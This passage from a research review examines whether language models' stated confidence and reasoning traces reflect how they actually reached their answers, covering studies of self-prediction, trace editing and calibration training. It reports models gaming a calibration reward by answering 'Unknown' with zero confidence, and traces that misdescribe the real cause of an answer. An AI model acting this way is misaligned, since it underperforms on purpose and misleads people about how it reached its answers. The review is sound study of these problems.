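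Comparing a model with near twins is a demanding test, but it also exposes a limit of the whole approach. An exact copy of a model will always predict the original as well as the original predicts itself, even if the original does use its own internal states. Privileged access is always relative to a particular set of outsiders, and the more closely they resemble the model, the less we can infer from a tie about where its report came from.

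### Explaining one's own decisions

A model's explanations may also contain information that an outside observer can't supply. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model's explanation of one decision helps other models predict its next one. In one task, a model reads a patient's profile, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains its decision. Another model then reads the profile of a slightly different patient and predicts what the first model will decide, first without the explanation and then with it.

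gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 30% of the possible improvement. To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced the model's explanation with one from a model of another family that had made the same decision. The predictors also came from other families.

| Model family | Gain from own explanation | Gain from another family's explanation | Difference in percentage points |
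|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The advantage is small but consistent, and it appears even when the outside model is stronger. Explanations from outside models produced 88% to 95% of the gain. Access to a reasoning trace may explain some of the difference, but Gemma 3, which doesn't write one, still had an advantage.

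A model could have even that advantage without a record of how it made its decision. A model that generally weighs age heavily will tend to mention age when it explains a diagnosis and to rely on age again with the next patient. It could produce a useful explanation by thinking from scratch about what matters in heart disease. The explanation would still contain information specific to that model, because another model might have different priorities.

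In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested a wider range of behaviour and found that models had no advantage in judging their own answers. Their software searched real conversations for odd replies, then edited the prompts to test what had caused them. In one case, Gemma 3 27B wrongly said that a line of code that picks a random number between 2 and 11 could go no higher than 9. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 replies when the code's two inputs were named "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

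Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether such edits would change their own replies and each other's. For each target model, both models trained on the same 23,944 examples. On more than a thousand new cases per target, the other model did as well as the target itself. Claude Opus 4.8, which only read the conversation and had no training on either model, scored about the same.

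This result is in tension with earlier work by Li and others, who found a self-advantage with the same pair of models in a narrower task. In that task, the prompt contained a hint, and the model had to say whether its answer would change without the hint. Karvonen and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the difference. The effect may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues found none in a hint task with other models. Or a model may need to learn its general habits from the examples before it can learn to use any private signal, which would take more data when the behaviour is so varied.

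### Labels taken from a model's own states

Some researchers have tried to avoid needing an outside observer by asking models to report measurements of their internal states. Singh and colleagues argue that this hasn't worked, because an observer could often guess the measurement from the text.

Ji-An and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with sentences about everyday conduct, some of which described a wrong. They fitted a probe that separated the two kinds of sentence by the model's internal states, then labelled each sentence according to its probe score. They showed the model some labelled sentences and had it label new ones. The model did well, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its own states. A later re-examination found that the labels largely followed whether the sentence described a wrong, which anyone can tell by reading it.

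Singh and colleagues shuffled the right and wrong labels before fitting the probe. The new probe still defined a direction in the model's internal states, but its scores no longer followed the meaning of the sentences. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B fell close to that of always giving the more common label.

The control removes the support for the original claim. It is weaker evidence that models can't report their states at all, because a direction fitted to shuffled labels is arbitrary and nothing in training would have taught the model to track it. A confidence signal could be different, since a model that stores an assessment of its answer may well have learned to use it.

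Singh and colleagues also challenged Lindsey's finding that models can sometimes detect a concept injected into their internal states. An outsider reading the text can't see an injection, so detecting one automatically counts as privileged access. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they injected nothing but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain topic. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B, which had detected some injections, often reported an injection in these trials too. When the models could also answer that the prompt had been changed, neither could reliably distinguish a changed prompt from an injection. The models may have noticed only that something was unusual, without identifying their own states as the source.

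### Reaching the same judgement by another route

If an observer matches the accuracy of a model's stated confidence, figures that good can be produced without access to the model, but the model may not have produced its own that way. For example, Gemma might rate the answer "Sydney" at 40% because of a signal stored just after the answer, while Qwen, the observer, arrives at 40% from its own knowledge of Australia. Changing the stored signal would change Gemma's figure but not Qwen's, even though the two are equally accurate.

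For the same reason, a model's stated confidence may not reflect an advantage present in its internal states. Ashuach and colleagues used probes to find the advantage on factual questions, and did not test whether the models' stated confidence reflected any of it. Miao and Ungar's results give some reason to doubt that it would, because the directions that predicted accuracy in their models were largely unrelated to those that predicted stated confidence.

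A model and an observer can also score equally while using different information. Suppose each misjudges 20 answers out of 100. If they misjudge the same 20, the model's confidence adds nothing to the observer's, but if they misjudge different ones, the model's confidence contains information that the observer's lacks, and combining the two could do better than either alone. Testing whether the model's stated confidence improves the observer's predictions would therefore be more sensitive than comparing their scores, although any improvement could still come from the model's knowledge of the subject instead of its knowledge of itself.

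## Written reasoning and the confidence that follows it

A reasoning model writes a trace that an observer can read along with the question and answer. If the trace reads "maybe Sydney, but I think parliament sits in Canberra", the observer can see that the model considered two cities. The model can also use this partial record of the answering process when it states its confidence, unless the software has removed the trace between turns.

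Written reasoning makes the confidence figure that follows it a report on the process only if the model bases the figure on that reasoning and the reasoning describes how the model reached its answer.

The trace also changes what the figure estimates. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence stated before reasoning from confidence stated after answering:

before: p(correct | question)

after: p(correct | question, trace, answer)

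If a model solves 60% of problems of a certain kind, then 60% is a reasonable confidence before it attempts one. If its written reasoning then contains an arithmetic slip, a reasonable confidence in the answer might be 5%.

### The same model with and without a trace

In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) investigated whether a model states its confidence by reading out a hidden belief about its answer, or whether it has no reliable belief to read and has to explore its possible answers in writing first. They tested DeepSeek R1-32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger R1 model, on 270 questions, mostly trivia and mathematics.

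The researchers controlled the length of the reasoning. When the trace reached a set number of tokens, the software ended it, and the model gave an answer and its confidence as a percentage. If the model finished early, the software added "Wait" to make it continue. For comparison, the researchers sampled ten answers to each question without reasoning and calculated the entropy over the answers' meanings.

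| Questions | Method | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 51% | 0.66 |
| Factual | Stated confidence, 200 tokens of reasoning | 53% | 0.84 |
| Factual | Entropy over ten answers | 47% | 0.89 |
| Mathematics | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 27% | 0.59 |
| Mathematics | Stated confidence, 200 tokens of reasoning | 56% | 0.73 |
| Mathematics | Entropy over ten answers | 25% | 0.86 |

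Across all questions, AUROC was 0.56 without reasoning. It rose to 0.80 within the first 500 tokens of reasoning and peaked at 0.88. Average confidence in correct answers stayed near 95%, while confidence in wrong answers fell to about 80%. The model was still overconfident, but its stated confidence had become useful for finding errors.

The results on factual questions are the most informative. Reasoning hardly changed how many the model got right, so more correct answers can't explain the better confidence ratings. Writing out the reasoning seems to have given the model information about its answers.

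Podolak and Verma's conclusion that the model has no hidden uncertainty information is too strong. An AUROC of 0.66 on factual questions without a reasoning trace is clearly better than guessing, and Gemma's stated confidence did better still on trivia with reasoning forbidden. The probe studies also found information about correctness that stated confidence left out. It is safer to conclude that this model makes poor use of whatever uncertainty information it has until some of it is in the text.

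### An outside reader of the trace

If the stated confidence summarizes what the trace contains, another model should be able to produce a similar figure from the trace alone. Podolak and Verma gave DeepSeek's traces to GPT-4o mini, which listed every candidate answer mentioned in a trace and then predicted which one DeepSeek would finally give. They measured GPT-4o mini's uncertainty as the entropy of the probabilities it assigned to the candidates. Entropy is higher for a trace that switches between Cambridge and London than for one that reaches Cambridge at once.

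With reasoning traces of about 3,400 tokens, the entropy of the reader's predictions separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence. The reader had no access to DeepSeek's internal states, and it predicted only which answer DeepSeek would give, not whether it was correct.

So ratings this accurate require nothing beyond the written trace. DeepSeek may well produce its figure as an outside reader would, from the number of alternatives in the trace and how firmly they are rejected. The figure would still be connected to the answering process, because the model generated those alternatives itself. But the connection would depend on written evidence, to which the model has no privileged access.

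The two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.57, though. Two summaries of the same evidence should agree more closely if the trace now holds almost the entire confidence signal, as Podolak and Verma say. DeepSeek and the reader may have been about equally accurate while making different mistakes. GPT-4o mini could also have used its own knowledge of where Charles Babbage was born, which no one had told it to ignore. And the prompt told DeepSeek to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned, so some traces contained remarks such as "I'm pretty confident about that". Podolak and Verma suggested in the preprint's abstract that the figure might be merely a statistic of the alternatives in the trace, but the abstract they published in November 2025 doesn't include this suggestion.

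A model that writes out its reasoning may still store a confidence signal. Kumaran and colleagues found a usable one after the answer in Magistral Small, which had reasoned at length.

### What changes when someone edits the trace

The reader experiment does not show whether the model uses the trace. Changing the trace tests that more directly, and Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) did so in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, as part of a larger comparison. They paired six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. All received the same instructions to work through the question, assess their confidence step by step and choose one of ten confidence ranges. The reasoning models had better ECE, AUROC and Brier scores in 33 of 36 combinations of model and question set.

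Higher accuracy doesn't explain the reasoning models' advantage. On one set of factual questions, GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its chat counterpart (57% against 64%), but its confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.72 against 0.64). Qwen3 would allow the cleanest comparison, because it can answer with or without lengthy reasoning using the same parameters. However, the tables list identical results in every column for Qwen3 with reasoning and a different model, QwQ, so one set is probably a copying error.

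Yoon and colleagues also cut traces off at ten-percent intervals and asked for an answer and a confidence figure at each point. In one trace, the answer was "Cleisthenes" throughout, but confidence changed. It rose after a passage on his creation of the council of 500, fell after one considering Pericles, and rose again after one ruling Pericles out. Calibration generally improved over the course of the traces for the reasoning models but showed no steady improvement for the chat models.

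They then used GPT-4.1 to edit the traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the same model that Podolak and Verma studied, and had the model state its confidence from the edited versions. These are the results on trivia:

| Trace | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the passage assessing confidence | 72% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 73% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
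| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 70% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Editing the reasoning trace barely changed the model's accuracy but did change its stated confidence, so that confidence depends on what the trace contains. Removing the rejected alternatives harmed the stated confidence most. This is consistent with the model's confidence being a summary of the evidence in the trace, because a trace with only supporting arguments makes every answer look secure. Removing the passage in which the model explicitly assessed its confidence made little difference.

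When GPT-4.1 rewrote the traces to remove expressions of doubt, the model became more overconfident, but its confidence ranked correct answers above wrong ones more reliably. It stated almost no figures other than 95% and 65%. The hedging seems to have affected how high the figures were, while something else in the trace determined which answers got 65%. I would treat the better ranking with some caution, because if GPT-4.1 softened fewer doubts where it recognized a mistake, its own knowledge could have leaked into the traces.

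A confidence figure requested partway through may also be only weakly related to what the model does next. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between confidence stated during a trace and whether the model committed to an answer, or 0.22 within a single run. If the model gives a figure when asked at "Pericles came later", that does not show it was tracking its confidence before the request.

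### Whether more reasoning makes models overconfident

Other studies seem to contradict these findings. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four reasoning models on five question sets and found that the models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. They also varied the amount of reasoning for two of the models, OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On difficult science questions, going from low to high reasoning effort raised average accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE got worse.

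If the changes on the science questions are in percentage points and the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence on those questions must also have risen by about 5 points. Extra reasoning apparently made the models more confident in both cases, and calibration improved only where accuracy rose more than confidence did.

The effect is clearest on questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these is zero, so ECE equals the average stated confidence. It rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude, so reasoning made the models more confident in wrong answers. Their ratings didn't necessarily get worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, because confidence in the right answers may have risen more. Mei and colleagues don't report AUROC, which measures this separation, so their results and Podolak and Verma's could both hold for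 the same model.

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thinking Out Loud* that the benefit of reasoning training depends on the questions. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with two models built from it, one trained on reasoning traces written by another model and the other trained with further reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
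| Competition mathematics | Chat model | 10% | 0.752 | 0.695 |
| Competition mathematics | Trained on traces | 66% | 0.240 | 0.813 |
| Competition mathematics | Plus reinforcement learning | 51% | 0.183 | 0.928 |
| SimpleQA | Chat model | 5% | 0.623 | 0.615 |
| SimpleQA | Trained on traces | 7% | 0.702 | 0.611 |
| SimpleQA | Plus reinforcement learning | 7% | 0.624 | 0.615 |

The model trained on traces is again R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Its ECE was 0.042 on Yoon and colleagues' trivia and 0.702 on SimpleQA. Much of that difference arises because the model rarely states confidence below 55%, as Yoon and colleagues observed. This adds little error when 73% of its answers are right, but when only 7% are right, never going below 55% would by itself produce an ECE of at least 0.48. The nearly constant AUROC is more troubling, since it means that reasoning training did not help the model distinguish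 its wrong SimpleQA answers from its right ones.

The reasoning models also seldom declined to answer. Across SimpleQA and a second factual set, the chat model left 2,492 questions unanswered, while the model trained on traces left 76 and the one with reinforcement learning left 63. Zeng and colleagues calculated ECE only on attempted questions, so the models were compared on different sets of questions. On the questions that all three attempted, ECE was still higher after training on traces (0.640 against 0.591). The much larger DeepSeek-R1 had a lower ECE on SimpleQA than DeepSeek-V3 (0.324 against 0.515).

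*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that reasoning models are still overconfident on factual questions, while a probe at the boundary between the reasoning trace and the answer is much better calibrated. Part of the probe's advantage is unsurprising, because a probe trained on correctness labels learns the right overall level of confidence from them.

Findings about how the length of a reasoning trace relates to confidence conflict mainly because studies make different comparisons. Zeng and colleagues found that longer traces went with lower confidence and lower accuracy. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) also found lower confidence with longer traces, on tasks that have several solutions. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found the same for models that process images, using token-based measures. Models write more when a question is hard, so a long trace is a sign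 of difficulty. Mei and colleagues instead gave models more room to reason about the same question and found that this raised confidence.

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) also varied how much a model could reason before answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash's overconfidence about climate statements grew from 6% without reasoning to 21.3% with up to 384 tokens of reasoning. But the model's task was to estimate how confident human experts were in each statement, so the result is weak evidence about its confidence in its own answers.

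Yoon and colleagues added "Wait," to finished traces and found no reliable improvement. Podolak and Verma found the largest gains in the first few hundred tokens, when the model went from no written alternatives to several. Once the model has raised and checked the plausible answers, continuing the trace may add more repetition than evidence.

Mei and colleagues also gave each trace to a fresh copy of the model and asked it to rate the original answer. When the prompt told the copy to look for flaws, calibration generally improved for DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini. The request may simply have lowered all their confidence ratings, which alone would improve their ECE. Claude became more overconfident, and the share of its ratings between 90% and 95% nearly doubled. This is harder to explain, but it shows that a model can become more confident in its own reasoning after rereading it critically.

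### A description that doesn't match the calculation

So far, the trace has served as evidence about whether an answer is right. Treating it as a record of how the model got the answer requires more evidence, because the trace can misdescribe that process even when the answer is correct.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Two pathways work in parallel. One estimates the sum, and the other uses the 6 and the 9 to determine that its last digit is 5. Together they produce 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

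Anthropic plausibly attributes the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain addition from explanations that people wrote, but it had to learn to do addition inside its own layers, where no such text could guide it. The explanation gives a correct method for adding 36 and 59, but the model used a different one.

The example applies only partly to reasoning written before an answer, because Claude explained its addition afterward and the carrying wasn't in the text while it calculated. If it had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" first, it could have used those words, and the trace might have described its method accurately. Unlike a later explanation, a trace can influence the answer, but experiments are needed to determine whether it does and whether anything outside the trace also influences the answer.

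### Reports of what influenced an answer

*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether models can identify such influences. In the test, a user asks a question and adds, for example, "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." The model answers and then, on a final line, names any supplied information that its answer depended on, or writes "none".

To test whether the suggestion mattered, the researchers ran the question four more times without it. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had given the suggested answer with it but gave that answer at most once without it. They counted it as making no difference if the model gave the suggested answer at least three times without it, or hadn't followed the suggestion when it was present. They left out the cases in between.

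The score weights both kinds of case equally:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential suggestions credited + share of other suggestions not credited)

Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on 1,708 questions about trivia and popular misconceptions. A model would score 0.50 by always writing "none" or by always crediting the user. The table shows some of these models' scores, along with those of an open model before and after training.

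| Model | Credited the suggestion when it was influential | Credited it when it made no difference | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |

Most models nearly always wrote "none", which is usually true because suggestions seldom changed their answers. Claude Opus 5.5 had only 126 influential cases, from two suggestions for each of the 1,708 questions. But if a model writes "none" every time, its statements can't be used to find the cases where a suggestion did change its answer.

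The instruction asked what the answer "depends on", and a model might interpret that phrase differently from the researchers. They meant that the answer would change without the information, but stating this explicitly made little difference to the score of untrained Qwen3-8B and lowered that of Qwen3-14B.

Zhou and colleagues then trained four open models on their own responses, replacing only the last line with a correct one. On a smaller test set, Qwen3-8B rose from 0.49 to 0.86. The other three started between 0.60 and 0.80 and finished between 0.85 and 0.90. Training with the correct lines shuffled among the examples left Qwen3-8B at 0.50, so learning the format wasn't enough.

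A model can earn part of the score by checking whether the answer matches the suggestion. Among answers that did match, which are the hard cases, Qwen3-8B improved from 0.49 to 0.77, so it had learned something about when it would have given the same answer without the suggestion. Zhou and colleagues don't claim that this is introspection, and it needn't be. A model could learn that it tends to need help with obscure questions, and an observer could learn the same thing from the same examples.

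A second method trained the model to acknowledge in its trace that the user's suggestion was shaping the answer. Balanced accuracy in identifying influences was then 0.74 for the traces but stayed at 0.50 for the final lines, where the model wrote "none" despite the acknowledgement in its trace. Training the final line also made it more likely to contradict the trace. When the trace contained a draft of that line, the final version contradicted the draft in 26% of responses, up from 2% before training.

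This is a useful check on the idea that a model's closing statements summarize its trace. Yoon and colleagues' edits show that stated confidence depends on the trace, but a model's statement about what influenced its answer may not reflect even an explicit remark in the trace. What a model draws from its trace seems to depend on the kind of closing statement and on what it was trained to write.

### Calibrated confidence beside an inaccurate trace

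Confidence based on an inaccurate trace can still be well calibrated, as long as convincing traces accompany correct answers often enough. If Claude had stated 99% confidence in its answer of 95 and cited the carried 1, the confidence would have been reasonable even though its account of its method was wrong.

The difference between a model's written reasoning and what produced its answer matters more when the reasoning omits an unreliable cause. Suppose a model receives 100 hard problems, each with a suggested answer, and 90 of the suggestions are correct. The model adopts every suggestion, writes a derivation that arrives at it, and states 90% confidence. Its expected calibration error is zero. Someone who reads the derivations would conclude that the model can solve these problems and knows how reliable its methods are. If it can solve only 40 of them by itself, it might write equally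 fluent derivations without the suggestions, still state 90%, and be wrong 60 times. Running the problems again without the suggestions would reveal this overconfidence, which the original calibration measurement can't detect.

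## Training models to state their confidence

Steering can correct a model's stated confidence from outside, whereas training changes the model so that it states better-calibrated confidence by itself. Several training methods have greatly reduced calibration error. But training reinforces whatever brings the stated confidence closer to its target, and a model can often get close by using only the question or the text of its answer. Better calibration therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the stated confidence reflects how the model reached its answer.

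### Labels from past accuracy

This line of work began when Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. They chose arithmetic because GPT-3's strengths and weaknesses there differ from people's, so copying how sure people sound wouldn't help. They divided the questions into narrow types by operation, number of digits and format, and measured how often GPT-3 was right on each type. They then trained it on about 10,000 examples of addition, subtraction and similar tasks to state, after each answer, its percentage of right answers on that type of question.

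The main test used questions with several right answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208?" GPT-3's median accuracy on these was 65%, compared with 21% on the training tasks. Its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, where lower is better. Using the same confidence for every answer, chosen to suit the training questions, scored 0.341. But on multiplication and division, GPT-3's stated confidence did no better than this constant (0.155 against 0.153), and its token probabilities did better than both (0.104).

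The training labels were crude, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. Every answer to a given type of question got the same label, whether it was right or wrong. GPT-3 fails most two-digit multiplications, so "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low label despite being easy and correct. A model that learned these labels perfectly would base its stated confidence on the type of question, regardless of its answer.

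To check whether GPT-3 had learned only surface signs of difficulty, Lin and colleagues fitted a simple model to the number of digits, the operation and the number format. The simple model did clearly worse than GPT-3 on multiplication and division (0.177 against 0.127) but about as well on questions with several right answers (0.297 against 0.290), where GPT-3 did worse than in the main test. They found that 50 examples in the prompt worked nearly as well as training, which suggests that GPT-3 already represented something relevant to its chances of success, possibly the difficulty of the question.

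### A rule that rewards accurate figures

Lin and colleagues thought reinforcement learning would be a more principled method. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many replies, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. To train confidence this way, the program needs a scoring rule, which turns the stated confidence q and the outcome (1 or 0) into a penalty. The Brier rule uses the squared gap behind the Brier score:

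penalty = (outcome − q)²

Suppose an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right. If the model states 0.9, the penalty is 0.01 when the answer is right and 0.81 when it is wrong. If it states 0.7, the two penalties are 0.09 and 0.49. On average:

stating 0.9: 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25

stating 0.7: 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

For any true chance p, the average penalty is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

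Changing the stated confidence q affects only the first term, which is zero when q equals the true chance p. The model therefore does best by stating the true chance, and a rule with this property is called proper. Some equally natural-looking rules are not proper, such as one that penalizes the absolute difference between confidence and outcome. Under that rule, when the true chance is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.42 for stating 0.7 but only 0.30 for stating 1.0. Training with it would teach the model to claim certainty about every answer that was more likely right than wrong.

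Even under a proper scoring rule, a model can be perfectly calibrated by always stating its average accuracy. If it gets 70% of history questions right and states 70% for every one, its average Brier penalty is 0.21. Suppose half of its answers have a 0.9 chance of being right and the other half 0.5. If the model could tell them apart and stated those figures, its average penalty would be 0.17. The Brier rule, unlike ECE, rewards that distinction. But the reward is the same whether the model bases the distinction on the topic, the wording of the answer or an internal state left over from answering.

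Several tests could distinguish a learned table of subjects from a readout of internal states. Researchers could ask the model the same question many times and, if it gives both right and wrong answers, check whether it states higher confidence in the right ones. Confidence based on the question alone wouldn't differ between them. The model might pass this test just by reading the text of its answer, so researchers could also train an outside model on the same questions, answers and marks and see whether it does as well. A more direct test is to change the internal states around the answer, as Kumaran and colleagues did in Gemma, and check whether training had made the stated confidence depend more on them. Researchers could also teach the model new history facts without any examples of confidence. Its stated confidence on questions about those facts should rise if it reads its internal states,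 but stay at 70% if it uses a learned table.

### Rewarding the answer and the figure together

Using the Brier rule alone has an odd consequence. A model that deliberately answers wrongly and states 0% confidence gets no penalty at all, whereas an honest attempt with a 0.7 chance of success costs 0.21. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solved this by adding a point for a correct answer:

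reward = outcome − (outcome − q)²

If the model states its confidence accurately, its average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². The honest attempt now earns 0.49 and the deliberate mistake 0. Because p² grows with p, the model also maximizes its average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The balance between the two terms matters in practice. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on the Brier penalty alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero. The paper also tests doubling the penalty while keeping one point for a correct answer. The average reward is then p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5, so the model gets a higher reward by giving up on hard questions.

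This is roughly what happened on questions from which Tan and colleagues had removed some of the source texts. The model's accuracy was 53% on the easy questions and 10% on the hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% for a model that they rewarded only for correctness. Near the end of training, some models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The same reward did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems and reduced accuracy to practically zero on another, so the incentive alone doesn't predict how far a model will exploit it.

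Tan and colleagues also compared rewards that are all highest on average when a model states its true chance of being correct, but that penalize overconfidence and underconfidence differently. Models tended to end up more overconfident when the reward was more lenient towards overconfidence. The general level of confidence that trained models state therefore depends partly on how the reward penalizes each kind of error, even when the ideal figure is the same.

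Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs. They first removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The model reasoned in writing, answered, analysed its uncertainty and then stated its confidence as a number. They also tested it on six sets of questions it hadn't trained on, covering trivia, obscure facts, common sense, science and mathematics.

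| Model | Accuracy, training subject | ECE, training subject | AUROC, training subject | ECE, new subjects | AUROC, new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Rewarded for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same answers, rated by a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Rewarded for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

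The model trained only for correctness must have stated close to 100% confidence almost every time, since 63% of its answers were right and its ECE was 0.37. Adding the calibration reward lowered accuracy by about one point and made the stated confidence useful. Some of that benefit carried over to new subjects, but the average error there was still large, at 0.21, as Damani and colleagues acknowledge.

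The improvement came mostly from the reward, not from writing about uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip its uncertainty analysis, ECE rose only to 0.09 on the training subject and 0.26 on new ones. Having the model trained for correctness write the analysis lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), uses the same combined reward but also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning.

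The classifier in the table is close to an outside observer, because it was a separate copy of Qwen2.5 7B that learned from marked examples to rate a solution after reading it. On the training subject, it did nearly as well as the model that rated itself. When Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with mathematics, the classifier separated right answers from wrong ones better than the self-rating model did (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67). The self-rating model caught up only after learning from 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. Confidence ratings of this quality therefore don't require access to the internal states of the model that produced the answer.

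On new subjects, the self-rating model did better than the classifier. Damani and colleagues suggest that this may be because the same model answers and rates, so its ratings can draw on representations it uses to solve the problem. That would link the ratings to the answering process, but the comparison can't establish the link. The self-rating model and the classifier rated answers from different models, and after training on mathematics, the self-rating model led the best classifier on new subjects by only 0.03.

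Damani and colleagues also checked the model's stated confidence without using an answer key. If a model gives different answers to the same question on different runs and only one can be right, its confidence in them should total no more than 100%. A model that stated 70% for every history question would reach 140% if it gave two different answers to one of them. The trained model's totals clustered around 100% on the subject it was trained on, but often exceeded 100% on new subjects. Totals near 100% are encouraging, but a model could also get them by recognizing questions on which it tends to split between two answers and stating 50% for each.

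### Agreement instead of correctness as the target

All these methods use an answer key to reward the model's stated confidence. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained models to express confidence that matches how much their own sampled answers agree, which requires no answer key.

The difference matters most when a model repeats a popular misconception in nearly every run. Training towards correctness should push its confidence close to zero, while training towards agreement should push it close to 100%. The low figure would better reflect whether the answer is true, but it would contain information from the answer key that played no part in producing the answer. The model might have learned, for instance, that questions about popular myths call for low confidence. Agreement is the better target for testing whether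 a model can report its own uncertainty, because it depends only on how the model answers.

To build their training data, Eikema and colleagues had a language model answer each of 5,654 questions about people, places and works ten times. They compared each answer with the other nine and gave it a phrase based on the share of those nine that didn't contradict it. For example, a share between 55% and 70% became "likely", and one above 90% became "certain". Another model worked the phrase into the answer, and the researchers then trained the original model on the results. Unlike the GPT-3 labels, these phrases can differ between answers to the same question.

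The confidence that the model learned to state also varies, in part, with the answer it gives. In one of the printed examples, the trained model called it "very likely" that Woody Allen had directed the film *Anything Else*, but in another sample it gave a different name and called that "almost impossible". Confidence based only on the question would not differ between the two answers. The model could produce the difference by judging how well each name fits the question, without any record of how it chose between them.

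Across three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the faithfulness score cMFG rose from 0.52 or 0.53 to between 0.71 and 0.79. These scores are weaker evidence than they look, since wording every answer as 50% sure would earn 0.75. A version that produced numbers through an added component never gave a figure above 0.8 and still got the best score, 0.81. It is more reassuring that the largest model varied its stated confidence. It labeled 34% of its answers "impossible" and 2% "certain", and used seven phrases in between for the rest.

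The largest model had similar scores on two other sets of factual questions, and its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points. Its answers varied in about the same way as before training, which matters because a model could otherwise match its stated confidence to its answers by changing the answers. Eikema and colleagues leave correctness to other kinds of training and accept that their models can still be confidently wrong.

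### A planned failure and an unplanned rescue

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes an attempt to train Gemma 3 4B to state its confidence, with a plan and stopping rule registered before any results were in. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set the confidence it was trained to state, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. This target differs somewhat from the sample agreement that the title suggests, because a question the model got wrong in the same way ten times would get 5%.

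Under the plan, training used only the 1,107 questions for which the most common answer was correct, to avoid training the model on wrong answers. This removed nearly all the low confidence figures. After training, the model stated high confidence almost every time. Its AUROC on 1,000 new trivia questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The registered rule was to stop after such a result.

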